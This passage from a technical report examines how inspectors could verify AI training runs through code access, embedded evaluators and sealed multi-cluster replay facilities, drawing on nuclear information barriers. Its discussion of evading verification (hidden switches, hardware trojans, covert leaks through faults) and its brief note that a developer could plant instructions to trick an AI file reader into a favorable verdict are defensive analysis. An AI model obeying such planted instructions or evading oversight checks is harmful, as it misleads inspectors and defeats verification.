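A successful replay shows only that the declared code and data produce the declared checkpoint. Someone still has to check that the code and data comply with the agreement. For instance, an inspector might need to confirm that the program doesn't load text from an undeclared source.

Random selective access could limit how much of the code inspectors read. Suppose a developer has 5,000 source files and inspectors open 50 at random on each visit. A secret in one file has a 1 percent chance of exposure per visit. If a violation leaves traces in 1 percent of the files, the inspectors have about a 40 percent chance of opening at least one of those files, because 1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.4. The method therefore works well when violations are widespread and secrets are concentrated. A developer that confined a violation to one file would have a 99 percent chance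 of hiding it from a single visit. The risk to secrets also grows with repeated visits, and after ten the chance that inspectors had opened the secret file would be nearly 10 percent.

### An inspector who remembers

If the secret file contained the fix for OPEN-1B's runaway step sizes, an inspector who opened it could memorize the fix. Thomas Landauer, a psychologist, estimated in 1986 that people add about two bits per second to their long-term memory. At that rate, an inspector who read code for eight hours would remember about 7 kilobytes of it, which is more than enough for a decisive method. The estimate is crude, and an expert who knew what to look for could probably do better. It suggests that a time limit long enough for inspectors to do their work would not protect methods.

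The developer could ask for less expert inspectors, who would learn less but would also be easier to fool. It could divide the code among several inspectors, but after the visit they might compare what they remembered. Secrecy agreements would help only if someone could prove a breach and punish it. A rival developer that started using the same method a year later could claim to have discovered it independently, and this might be true.

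The developer could instead hide part of the code. Inspectors would see what goes into a secret function and what comes out, but not how it works. In the OPEN-1B example, they would see that the function receives a group of weights and returns one step size, and that it cannot read files or use the network. That would be enough to rule out hidden training data. But inspectors might also want to test the function, and a simple formula is easy to work out that way. They would find that doubling all the weights doubles the step size and that changing the sign of a weight has no effect, and a few more tests would reveal the whole formula.

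Managed access can therefore make stealing a method slower and riskier, but it cannot hide the method from an expert who has to examine the code that implements it. If a method is valuable enough, the only safe course is probably to let no inspector read it or test it freely.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

The closest current practice is at AI companies, which have begun to let outside evaluators work in their offices. In October 2026, Anthropic announced "employee-like" access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. It wants evaluators to see this unpublished information and publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*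 (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies the six evaluators' equipment and workspace.

Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto METR's conclusions, as Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Under older terms, Anthropic could have blocked publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), but it did not redact anything.

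A developer with the power to redact can still remove much of the evidence. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up its research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data, including figures on training compute. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators freely stated their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. This resembles the OPCW inspectors' duty to report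 how much access they had.

OpenAI followed in November with a program for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the company's list of what assessors may receive, depending on the assessment. The list includes checkpoints, source code and training data, which are most of what a replay needs. None of the announced assessments is a replay, but OpenAI is evidently willing to show such material to some outsiders under contract.

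Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce staff will work on site for six weeks, using devices that OpenAI provides. OpenAI must approve each staff member after screening them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff can ask for more access, and will report which requests OpenAI declined. OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. However, the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full version, and Transluce can take disputes to the committee.

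Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's account of its publication rules, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

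Critics think these limits are too tight. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that few can talk freely to employees. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Von Arx is probably right that casual conversations help evaluators find what they have missed in an open-ended study of safety, but a replay inspector would need them much less.

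The evaluators also have to protect what they learn. In February, METR (2026) described its precautions, which include background checks, mock questioning to practice deflecting sensitive questions, and six levels of confidentiality. Only the people working on a particular evaluation can see the model's output, and they refer to unreleased models by code names such as "playful-panda". METR also warns staff not to confirm that they lack access to something, since this helps a listener narrow down the possibilities. An international inspectorate could copy most of these practices, but it would also attract hackers, as METR has. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried to reach internal data through an exposed connection in May. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considers both incidents near misses.

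### Why a rival's inspectors are different

Anthropic and OpenAI chose their evaluators, and can sue them or end their access if they leak. The evaluators depend on their reputation for discretion to get further work. Many also know people at the companies. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that METR is neither independent nor powerful enough to act as a check. These ties may well weaken METR's scrutiny, but they also help to explain why a company would trust it with secrets.

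An inspector from a rival state would have few of these reasons to keep quiet. Treaty inspectors usually have immunity from prosecution, and this one would go home to a government that might reward a leak. That government could also debrief the inspector for weeks, and even an honest inspector might not be able to refuse.

Redaction would probably also be less useful if the inspectors worked for a rival government. Readers of a redacted METR report have to trust conclusions without seeing all the evidence, and many will, because METR has no obvious reason to favor a false conclusion. A rival government would probably not accept a report from which the developer had removed the most informative parts, especially if its own inspectors had seen them. The developer would also gain little from removing them, because the inspectors could tell their government in person what they said.

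*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues) calls this conflict the transparency-security tradeoff and considers it the central political challenge for some AI agreements. Replay may avoid some of this conflict because inspectors have a narrower question to answer than today's evaluators do. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that AI companies don't usually make structured safety claims that outsiders could cleanly verify, so evaluators have to look around and use their judgment. A training transcript is a structured claim, and a computer can compare a replayed checkpoint with the declared one without showing either to a person.

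## Can a sealed facility run the replay for both sides?

A sealed facility would run the replay and release only a verdict, but it is hard to find computers whose results both sides will trust. Shavit's 2023 design assumes the two sides can agree on which computers to use, while a 2026 design lets each side bring its own. Nobody has built either facility.

### The neutral cluster

Shavit proposes running the replay on a neutral cluster of AI chips that both sides trust. The developer can check that the cluster has no connection to the outside world and no persistent storage. A third party could run the cluster, or the two sides could oversee it jointly.

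At agreed intervals, the inspector enters the hashes and the developer loads the files. The cluster checks the files, replays the segment and reports only "pass" or "fail". The inspector can also have the cluster run other programs on the files, for example to test whether the finished model exceeds a capability limit. The inspector would then not need to do much of the reading that makes a managed-access visit risky.

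Shavit expects compatible clusters to be hard to maintain, and suggests building one for each type of AI chip. Inspectors could instead ask the developer for extra evidence that would be hard to produce for a fake run, such as more checkpoints between two declared ones, each with a lower loss than the last. The developer would compute these in its own data center and the neutral cluster would only check them, so the cluster wouldn't need to train large models. Shavit leaves this idea to future research.

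Later authors reject the assumption that rival states could trust the same chips. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that a manufacturer could alter a chip in ways that even a close inspection would miss, and recommends that researchers give much less priority to developing chips that both sides could trust. The draft also puts the facility inside the developer's own data center, so that confidential files never leave the site, even in encrypted form.

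### Each side's machines in one room

Cankaya's facility contains at least three small clusters, each sealed off from outside networks. The developer trusts one, the inspector trusts another, and a third party trusts a third. The clusters use different hardware and software from different suppliers. Every input goes to all the clusters, and results leave only if they agree. Guards, cameras and sensors watch the equipment.

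The inspector's cluster handles the real weights, so the developer has to control everything that enters or leaves it. Cankaya does this with optical parts simple enough for both sides to examine.

The inspector's requests arrive over a one-way fiber link, called a data diode. Only the sending end has a laser and only the receiving end has a light detector, so the receiving machine has no ordinary way to reply. A component between the two ends blocks light traveling backward. The developer also monitors the fiber on both sides of this component and would notice any light coming back.

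Results leave over a separate link, where passive splitters give the developer a copy of everything sent. The developer compares this copy with the message its own cluster computed, so it would notice any extra data from the inspector's cluster. The simplest splitter is made of glass fibers with their cores fused together. It has no electronics that could hide a program, and a technician can examine it under a microscope. For a closer check, either side could remove a splitter at short notice and send it to a laboratory.

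A malicious machine could still hide information in the way it sends a correct message, for instance by slightly changing the wavelength of the light or slightly delaying its reply. The developer's hardware therefore converts each outgoing signal from light to electricity, then sends it again with its own laser. It can also hold messages and release them in batches or at random times.

The developer's hardware might change "fail" to "pass", so another splitter returns a copy of the new signal to the inspector's cluster, which compares it with the original. It is less clear how that cluster would raise an alarm if the two signals differed, since the developer's hardware controls its only outgoing connection. Cankaya lists secure alarm channels among the open problems for similar equipment.

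Cankaya and colleagues' traffic-hashing device uses many of the same parts and adds a way to generate random numbers that neither side controls. Each side's device picks a number and hands over a commitment to it, then both reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the bits differ and 0 where they match. If one picked 1011 and the other 0110, the result is 1101. In practice, the numbers would be much longer. The result is random as long as at least one device picked randomly. A replay facility could choose segments this way, which would prevent an inspector from always asking for the final checkpoint.

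### A fast machine that doesn't know the answer

A chip fast enough to replay training is so complex that even its owner may not be able to secure it fully. Cankaya therefore divides each cluster into an instructor and an executor. The instructor is a small, simple device that can hash files, check that both sides have signed a program, and compare results. The executor does the heavy computation and can consist of ordinary GPUs, which nobody has to trust.

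The instructor gives the executor the starting checkpoint, the batches and the code, but not the declared end checkpoint. Even an executor that the developer had tampered with couldn't easily return a convincing false result, because it wouldn't have the declared checkpoint to copy.

The executor could skip the training if it already had the expected result. Suppose the inspector picks two neighboring segments, from W_0 to W_k and from W_k to W_2k. If the executor replays the later segment first, it receives W_k as a starting point and could then return that file as the result of the earlier segment. Replaying segments in chronological order, or wiping the executor between them, would prevent this. The developer might also hide the expected result in the input files, which would be fairly easy for a chatbot's reply but much harder for a checkpoint of several terabytes.

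The instructor might be a custom FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. Cankaya points to TrustGuard, a research system in which a small "sentry" checks a processor's work before letting any results out. Its makers tested it in simulation and built a prototype sentry from 3,543 lines of hardware code, which is short enough to try to prove mathematically that it works correctly. But TrustGuard relies on a single trusted sentry, and Cankaya's design needs several that check one another.

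### One segment, from request to verdict

Cankaya traces a request to a finished model through the facility. A segment of training would follow much the same path:

1. The inspector sends the hashes for one segment through the one-way link.
2. The developer sends in the matching files: both checkpoints, the batches, the code, and a record of the hardware and software used. Splitters deliver them to all three clusters.
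3. Each instructor confirms that the files match the hashes.
4. Each executor receives everything except the end checkpoint and performs the k training steps.
5. Each instructor compares the result with the declared end checkpoint.
6. Agreed software checks the code and data against the rules.
7. The clusters compare their verdicts.
8. If they agree, the developer's hardware sends out the verdict again, and both sides receive a copy.

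Loading a 14 TB checkpoint of a trillion-weight model over a 100-gigabit link would take about 19 minutes, so the replay would probably take much longer than moving the files.

If the clusters find no problem, the outgoing message contains only the hashes the inspector asked about. If they find a violation, the message can also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

If a file is missing or doesn't match its hash, the process ends early and the developer fails the check outright. A replay that gives the wrong checkpoint may mean the developer lied, but an error in the software record or a technical fault could also cause it, so Cankaya calls for an investigation. If the clusters disagree with one another, the facility releases no verdict and an investigation begins.

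### What changes with who trusts the machines

| Who trusts the replay machines | What the inspector can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides trust one cluster | Anything the agreed programs can measure | The cluster may not deserve the trust |
| Only the inspector | Anything, including how the code works | The machines may leak the developer's secrets |
| Each side trusts its own cluster | Anything, if the clusters agree | Leaks, disputes and shared flaws |
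| Only the developer | Only what the inspector can measure from outside | The machines may give a false account of what they ran |

Cankaya and colleagues assume that the inspector trusts the replay cluster, although no inspector sees the files directly. Software on such a cluster can read the actual code and weights, so the inspector can be fairly sure which program ran. The software may still misjudge whether that program obeys the rules, because Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, implies that no method can correctly predict the behavior of every possible program. An agreement would therefore have to restrict how developers write their training code, or accept that the software will sometimes be wrong.

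An AI model could read some of the files that are too sensitive to show human inspectors. Cankaya cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and can return only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". Operators could erase the model after the inspection, which isn't possible with a person who has memorized a training method. But a developer could hide instructions in the files to trick the model into returning a favorable answer.

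Shavit hoped inspectors could keep some tests secret, so that a developer couldn't prepare a forgery to pass them. That would be difficult in Cankaya's facility, because the developer's cluster has to run the same tests. But the inspector could still apply new tests to old records. Before committing to a forged transcript, a developer would have to guess which tests the inspector might invent years later.

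Even with all the optical controls, a developer would have good reason to worry about inspector-trusted machines. Outside the replay room, Cankaya's system can tolerate small hidden signals between the developer and its own data center, because the results of undeclared AI work are usually too large to send that way. Inside the room, the inspector's machine has access to secrets, and Cankaya warns that leaking even a few bits could matter. Radio signals, power cables or sound might carry those bits out. But the room may need only three server racks, so the two sides could guard it much more closely than a whole data center.

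Inspectors could put a room in every data center, but each room would be another place where secrets could leak. With fewer rooms, developers would have to send their data between sites.

### When the clusters disagree

Rounding differences could make clusters disagree even when all of them are working properly. Three clusters with different hardware would usually arrive at slightly different weights. If their errors were all well below the cut-off, all three would still pass the segment. But if the cut-off were 1 percent and the clusters measured errors of 0.98, 0.99 and 1.01 percent, two would pass the segment and one would fail it. An honest developer would rarely come so close to a sensible cut-off, but a dishonest one might aim for it and blame the disagreement on faulty equipment.

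Exact replay avoids this problem, but OPEN-1B's reproducible software made training about five times as expensive. Cankaya proposes instead that developers train at full speed and the replay machines imitate the original chips' rounding. So far this has worked only for finished models, and Cankaya has not yet optimized the imitation program for speed.

Exact arithmetic would also help the clusters find the cause of a dispute without showing anyone the weights. Each cluster could store a hash of its training state after every step. In a 1,000-step segment, they would first compare the hashes from step 500. If those matched, the error must have come later, so they would compare step 750 next and keep halving the range. About ten comparisons would find the first step where the hashes differed. The clusters could then search within that step for the first operation on which they disagreed, which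 a small trusted device could repeat. Cankaya doesn't specify a procedure like this, but some systems for checking outsourced computation already use one.

Repeating the replay would resolve many one-off faults, and such faults could be common. Cankaya and colleagues use figures from Meta's training of Llama 3 to estimate that hardware fails unexpectedly about once per 50,000 GPU-hours. Three clusters of 500 GPUs each, running for 20 hours, would use 30,000 GPU-hours and have about a 45 percent chance of at least one failure.

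Most of these failures would probably delay the verdict rather than make it wrong, but a spy could disguise a signal as one of them. The inspector's machine could send one bit of information by failing on purpose. Cankaya suggests that the two sides agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate if it is exceeded. If accidental faults are this common, that limit would have to be fairly high. The facility could hide many faults by restarting from a saved state and always releasing the verdict at a fixed time.

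### False alarms

Readers of the online version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* questioned whether the design would deter cheating. A single detection is a strong deterrent only if it clearly shows guilt. One reader expected AI inspectors to raise so many false alarms that a cheating developer could persuade the other side to ignore them.

Cankaya recognizes the danger and warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if the inspector treated every bug as a deliberate violation. The draft recommends testing the system to find the usual causes of false alarms. The two sides would also agree in advance on increasingly intrusive investigations, which must end by identifying either a technical error or malice. Cankaya leaves out the details of those investigations, considering them partly political. Another reader replied that the false-alarm rate is a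 technical property of the detector and limits what any investigation could conclude. This is a fair criticism, because even a good procedure would struggle if most of its cases were false alarms.

False alarms may be a less serious problem for training than for everyday use of AI. If the software wrongly flagged 0.01 percent of innocent cases, an inspector who checked 22 segments would have only a 0.2 percent chance of a false alarm. But Cankaya's system would also screen millions of ordinary workloads a day, and the same error rate would produce a hundred false alarms per million. Comparing checkpoints exactly should cause very few errors. Vague rules that require judgment, such as a ban on dangerous training data, would probably cause more.

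### Freezing the software

One reader objected that exact replay requires every part of the software to behave predictably, including the data pipeline and outside vendors' programs that the developer can't change. Any update could break the replay without anyone noticing, so developers would have to stop updating their software or keep testing it, and might move important work to computers outside the agreement.

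Cankaya replied that finished models already give repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that developers have their own reason to want repeatability, since it makes training more stable. The reader accepted the point about finished models but not about training, where each step depends on all the earlier ones. Checkpoints partly help, but the software still has to give repeatable results between them. Cankaya suggested starting with finished models and auditing models after training until inspectors are ready to verify the training itself.

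Developers may not have to freeze their software completely, because they could archive each version and supply the one used for the chosen segment. The facility would then sometimes have to run old software with known security flaws, which makes its isolation even more important.

Training across several data centers would be harder to check, because the links between them carry too much data to record cheaply. Cankaya suggests recording random samples from these links without letting the developer know which ones, but expects future data centers to be large enough that most developers can train in one place.

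### Flaws that the clusters share

Duplicate machines offer little protection if the same attack works on all of them. To fake a pass, a developer would have to make the inspector's cluster and the third party's cluster produce the same false message. This would be very difficult if the clusters had nothing in common, but a single flaw in a shared software library might be enough. The developer could also build a copy of the facility and practice the attack in secret.

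Cankaya therefore wants the clusters to use independently sourced components and share as little code as possible. They have to share some, because all three run the developer's training program. The executors could probably use the same model of GPU, since they aren't given the expected answer. It matters more that the instructors differ, because they make the comparison. This should be easier because the instructors are simple, and more manufacturers can produce a simple chip than an advanced AI chip.

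Evidence on how well this works against sophisticated attacks is limited. Cankaya cites SAFER PATH, a design that runs programs on several untrusted processors in case some contain malicious circuits. The design calls for physically different processors, but the prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip.

### Costs and prototypes

Cankaya wants the whole verification system to cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent. For a fixed number of checks, replay takes a smaller share of the original computation when the run has more segments. Replaying 22 of OPEN-1B's roughly 810 segments on each of three clusters would take about 8 percent of the original computation. If a frontier run had 10,000 segments, the same number of checks would take about 0.7 percent.

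Saving that many checkpoints might be affordable. For a model with a trillion weights, 10,000 checkpoints of 14 TB each would fill about 5,000 hard drives of 28 TB. At the early-2026 price that Cankaya and colleagues give, €500 per drive, the drives would cost €2.5 million. The developer would also lose some training time while saving the checkpoints.

The three-rack estimate for the facility seems optimistic for training. An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so each cluster would need about 100 of them just to hold 14 TB, and more for the calculations. Slower memory could reduce the number of H200s but would lengthen the replay.

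The data-flow controls are closer to existing technology than the replay room. Engineers have built equipment that removes hidden signals from network traffic at 100 gigabits per second, the speed of a typical data-center link, and the German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its traffic. Cankaya and colleagues have simulated their traffic-hashing device in software at about 39 megabits per second, but the complete device still needs testing in hardware.

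Cankaya has not yet settled how to install each side's machines in the replay room or supply them with power securely. It is also unclear who would build the transmitter that feeds the same files to every cluster.

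## How can both sides trust the inspector's equipment?

A replay room that holds each side's machines is useful only if neither side can tamper with the other's equipment. Nuclear arms control has had the same problem since the late 1980s, on a much smaller scale. To check that a sealed container holds a warhead, an inspector has to bring a radiation detector close to it, and the radiation can reveal details of the weapon's design.

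### Certification and authentication

Before a detector goes near a weapon, the host state must check that it won't store or transmit secrets, a step arms controllers call certification. The inspector must check that the device works as specified and that nobody has altered it to give false results, which is called authentication. *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers* (Tolk, 2007) lists procedures for both. The host should test for radio emissions, sound and unexpected signals on cables, and for subtler leaks. For example, a detector that finishes counting early reveals that the radiation source is strong.

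Certification makes authentication harder. The host may want to open the device without the inspector present to look for a hidden transmitter, but it could then also install a way to cheat. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls certification "a prime opportunity for tampering by the host". If the inspector then takes the device back to check it again, the host can't be sure the inspector hasn't added something. However often the device changes hands, whoever held it last could have altered it after the other side's final check.

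New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, mostly favored the host. Inspectors who supplied their own equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days before an inspection. The host had eight hours to examine it and could partly take it apart, with the inspectors present. The host also stored it between visits. The inspectors checked that their neutron detectors responded to a test source, but did little or nothing to check the software for tampering. This was probably acceptable because the detectors were simple and mainly confirmed that an object was not nuclear. Vavrek and colleagues expect that a treaty that involved measuring warheads directly would need much stricter authentication.

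### The UK-Norway information barrier

An information barrier measures something secret but displays only an agreed answer. Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which doesn't, began designing one together in 2007. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and the United Kingdom, 2010) describes a germanium detector, which measures the energies of gamma rays, connected to a battery-powered electronic unit. The unit compared these energies with those expected from the declared material. It showed a green light if the material was there and a red light if there was too little or none, then deleted the data.

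Each country built a prototype, and they tried both in June 2009 at a simulated weapons laboratory in Norway. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain the inspector, and the mock weapon contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the hosts took the weapon apart, and it confirmed the material each time.

The exercise did not test whether the barrier could withstand cheating. The host supplied the equipment used inside the laboratory, and the two sides only pretended to authenticate and certify it. A green light also could prove only that the object contained the right kind of material, not that it was a weapon.

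The team later adapted the barrier to measure plutonium. Weapons-grade plutonium contains a high proportion of the isotope plutonium-239, but a state may want to keep the exact proportion secret. The new version therefore reported only whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), the team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its accuracy, and tested it again on standard samples in 2014. The barrier could then identify weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The two governments still called it a research tool and said using it in a real inspection would be challenging.

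Other projects had similar trouble. For the Trilateral Initiative, a program of the United States, Russia and the IAEA, American researchers built a barrier that used five computers to measure six properties of a sample. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) conclude that after thirty years of work, nobody had demonstrated a system that both convinced a host it was safe to use on secret objects and gave an inspector high confidence in the result.

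### Flaws that tests and microscopes can miss

Testing cannot rule out what Tolk calls a hidden switch, which lets a cheat make the equipment work correctly in tests and give false results in use. If only one 64-bit number triggers the switch, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 300 years, on average, to find it. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, 2016), which Cankaya quotes, found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

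The chip itself may contain a hardware trojan, a malicious change to its circuits that need not add any parts. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed how a manufacturer could sabotage transistors without altering the chip's layout, by changing their dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. Their example weakened a random-number generator so that its output still looked random but an attacker could guess it. A replay facility would need random numbers to choose segments, so a developer could use a trojan like this to work out which segments it could safely fake.

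Cankaya considers such trojans nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope, but that may be too pessimistic. In 2014, Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues stripped chips down to the relevant layer and could see dopant changes with an electron microscope. Changes to the layout are easier to find. In 2023, Endres Puschner and colleagues compared microscope images of four chips with their design files and found 37 of 40 deliberate alterations. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, and leading AI chips have even smaller features. This kind of inspection also destroys the chip, so it can't directly show that the chip the inspector wants to use is free of trojans.

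### Devices simple enough to check

Brotz, Hymel and colleagues expect processors to be the hardest parts to authenticate (*Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, 2016). The inspector has to confirm that the design does only what it should, that no step of development or manufacturing adds anything to it, and that nobody changes the device while it is in use. A custom chip can leave out the many functions of a general-purpose processor that the device doesn't need, but it costs more.

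Kütt and Glaser instead built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped the entire circuit. The designers of a 1970s processor are also very unlikely to have planted a flaw to defeat a nuclear inspection device that nobody had yet invented. The barrier sorts gamma rays into 12 energy bands and compares the counts M with those from a trusted reference object, T:

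χ² = Σ (M − T)²/T

A large χ² means the objects differ. The device clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little cesium added, using 150 measurements of each. Kütt and Glaser still want a way to confirm that a particular 6502 processor is genuine, perhaps with X-ray microscopy.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a device with no processor, built from about 500 ordinary electronic components that are all large enough to check individually. Its circuit counts neutrons that arrive within agreed time windows, discards everything else, and shows the total on a row of lights. Only 15 of the components carry the detector's raw signal. The device could distinguish highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium. But Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could swap a component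 during manufacture or shipping, and they have not worked out how to authenticate the detector, power supply and cables.

Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, propose a sensor that doesn't rely on trusted electronics. The sensor material itself produces data that are hard to fake. Replay has no obvious equivalent, because repeating a training step requires a computer.

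The two sides could also supply different parts of the same device. In *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware*, the host provides the hardware that processes the secret measurements, and the firmware is supplied separately. This gives the host less reason to fear a hidden transmitter, but the inspector still has to worry about what the host's hardware does with the firmware.

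### Seals, fingerprints and guards

After both sides approve a device, they need to know that nobody has changed it. A tamper-evident enclosure has to show that someone got in, but it doesn't have to keep them out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that AI hardware should be tamper-evident rather than absolutely tamper-proof, and compares this standard with the IAEA's approach to nuclear verification.

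A seal also needs a feature that is hard to copy, or a cheat could break it and attach a new one. In the Norwegian exercise, the inspectors put adhesive mixed with glitter on each seal. The flakes settled at random, so the inspectors could photograph them and later flick between old and new pictures to spot any difference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) suggests embedding monitoring electronics in clear resin with reflective particles. If the pattern still matches, the resin is probably the original, but the electronics inside could already have been compromised when it set.

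The glitter worked well, but some of the Norwegian seals peeled off the painted walls. Others were hard to photograph where they were placed, and vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection. Cankaya would therefore use seals only as an extra layer, and have cameras, sensors or guards watch the equipment continuously. Guards from different backgrounds could also watch one another. Using guards takes many people, and during the Norwegian exercise the inspectors sometimes outnumbered the host's staff, so some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

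An inspector can also test whether a device has changed while the host had it. Vavrek and colleagues fed a detector a random sequence of settings, recorded the results, and later repeated the sequence to see whether the results still matched. They then attacked the detector's software. One attack duplicated 10 percent of the gamma-ray detections during the inspection, which would let a host secretly remove 10 percent of the radioactive material from a weapon. The test caught this and a second kind of attack. It would probably miss a hidden switch that responded only to an input outside the test sequence.

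Such a test would be easier to interpret on a replay machine with exact arithmetic, because any difference would be suspicious. With a radiation detector, the inspector has to allow for random variation in the counts. But the inspector would have to run the test inside the replay room, because the developer wouldn't let a machine that had held the weights leave.

### Choosing equipment at random

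To make tampering riskier, a supplier could deliver many identical units and let the two sides choose one at random. A laboratory would take some of the others apart. Tolk also recommends "blind buys", in which the inspector purchases parts anonymously so that an adversary doesn't know which ones to alter.

The formula for catching false training records also applies here. If a fraction p of the units has been altered and the laboratory recognizes every altered unit it examines, the probability of finding at least one in a sample of n units is 1 − (1 − p)^n, as long as the batch is much larger than the sample.

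| Share of units altered | Examine 5 | Examine 10 | Examine 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 5% | 10% | 39% |
| 10 percent | 41% | 65% | 99% |
| 50 percent | 97% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If exactly one unit in a batch of 100 has been altered and the laboratory examines n units, its chance of finding the altered one is n/100, because it never examines the same unit twice. Examining ten units would miss the altered one 90 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the laboratory would have to examine, and therefore destroy, 95 units.

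This may not matter if the inspection needs only one unit. Someone who altered one of the 100 units would have a 1 percent chance of getting it into use, and a 10 percent chance of being caught if the laboratory examined ten. For a 50 percent chance of getting an altered unit into use, they would have to alter half the batch, and the laboratory would then almost certainly catch them.

The odds are much worse for a replay cluster that needs 100 GPUs. If the two sides bought 110 and destroyed ten, a single altered GPU would have a 91 percent chance of ending up in the cluster. That GPU might hold only a small share of the weights, but it would probably run the same kernels as the others and could expose the developer's methods.

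The formula also assumes that the laboratory can recognize an altered unit. If it recognizes only half of them, p has to be halved. If the manufacturer put the same trojan in every chip, comparing the chips with one another would not reveal it. MIRI proposes random teardowns of data-center hardware but is unsure whether they favor the inspector or the cheat.

Tolk warns that random selection must stop once a device has measured something secret, because the device can't then go to an outside laboratory. The UK-Norway team made the same exception for its barrier. Inspectors could examine most of the modules after use, but not the one that processed the data.

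### From detectors to racks of AI chips

These methods work best on simple equipment, and AI chips are very complex. An NVIDIA H100 has about 80 billion transistors, roughly 19 million times as many as the old 6502 processor. Old processors are too slow to replace AI chips. Training a trillion-weight model on a single token takes about three trillion multiplications, which would take a 6502 about ten years at 10,000 multiplications per second.

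A replay cluster also has much more data to keep secret, perhaps 14 TB of weights and optimizer state, compared with the 512 bytes in which the Apple IIe stored its gamma-ray measurements. Baker and colleagues list several unsolved problems in securing AI hardware, including how to check a scan of a chip against its design and how to build tamper-proof enclosures for servers. They also say someone still has to build small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

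The methods should carry over better to the simple equipment around the AI chips. Both sides can inspect optical splitters and one-way links much as they would the components of an analog information barrier. Cankaya wants network taps to have circuits that nobody can reprogram and to read only the addressing information in network traffic. Such taps would still be far more complex than a nuclear detector because they have to keep up with a data center's traffic. For the AI chips, having each side repeat the computation on its own machines seems more promising than trying to prove that any one machine can be trusted.

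Replay has one advantage over warhead inspection, which is that the inspector can check the developer's files against hashes received earlier. The UK-Norway team had no way to confirm that the first object the host presented was a real weapon. The two sides could also test their machines on a public training run such as OPEN-1B, where everyone knows the correct result. This would reveal ordinary faults, but not a well-designed hidden switch.

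Repairs would be a persistent weakness because hardware would probably fail often. Each repair could require someone to break a seal and install a part that the other side had not examined, so the facility would need a stock of spare parts that both sides had chosen at random and sealed in advance. The broken part might still hold secrets, so the developer would want to keep or destroy it, but the inspector might need it to determine whether the failure was deliberate.

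## Can the secure enclaves in commercial GPUs protect the replay?

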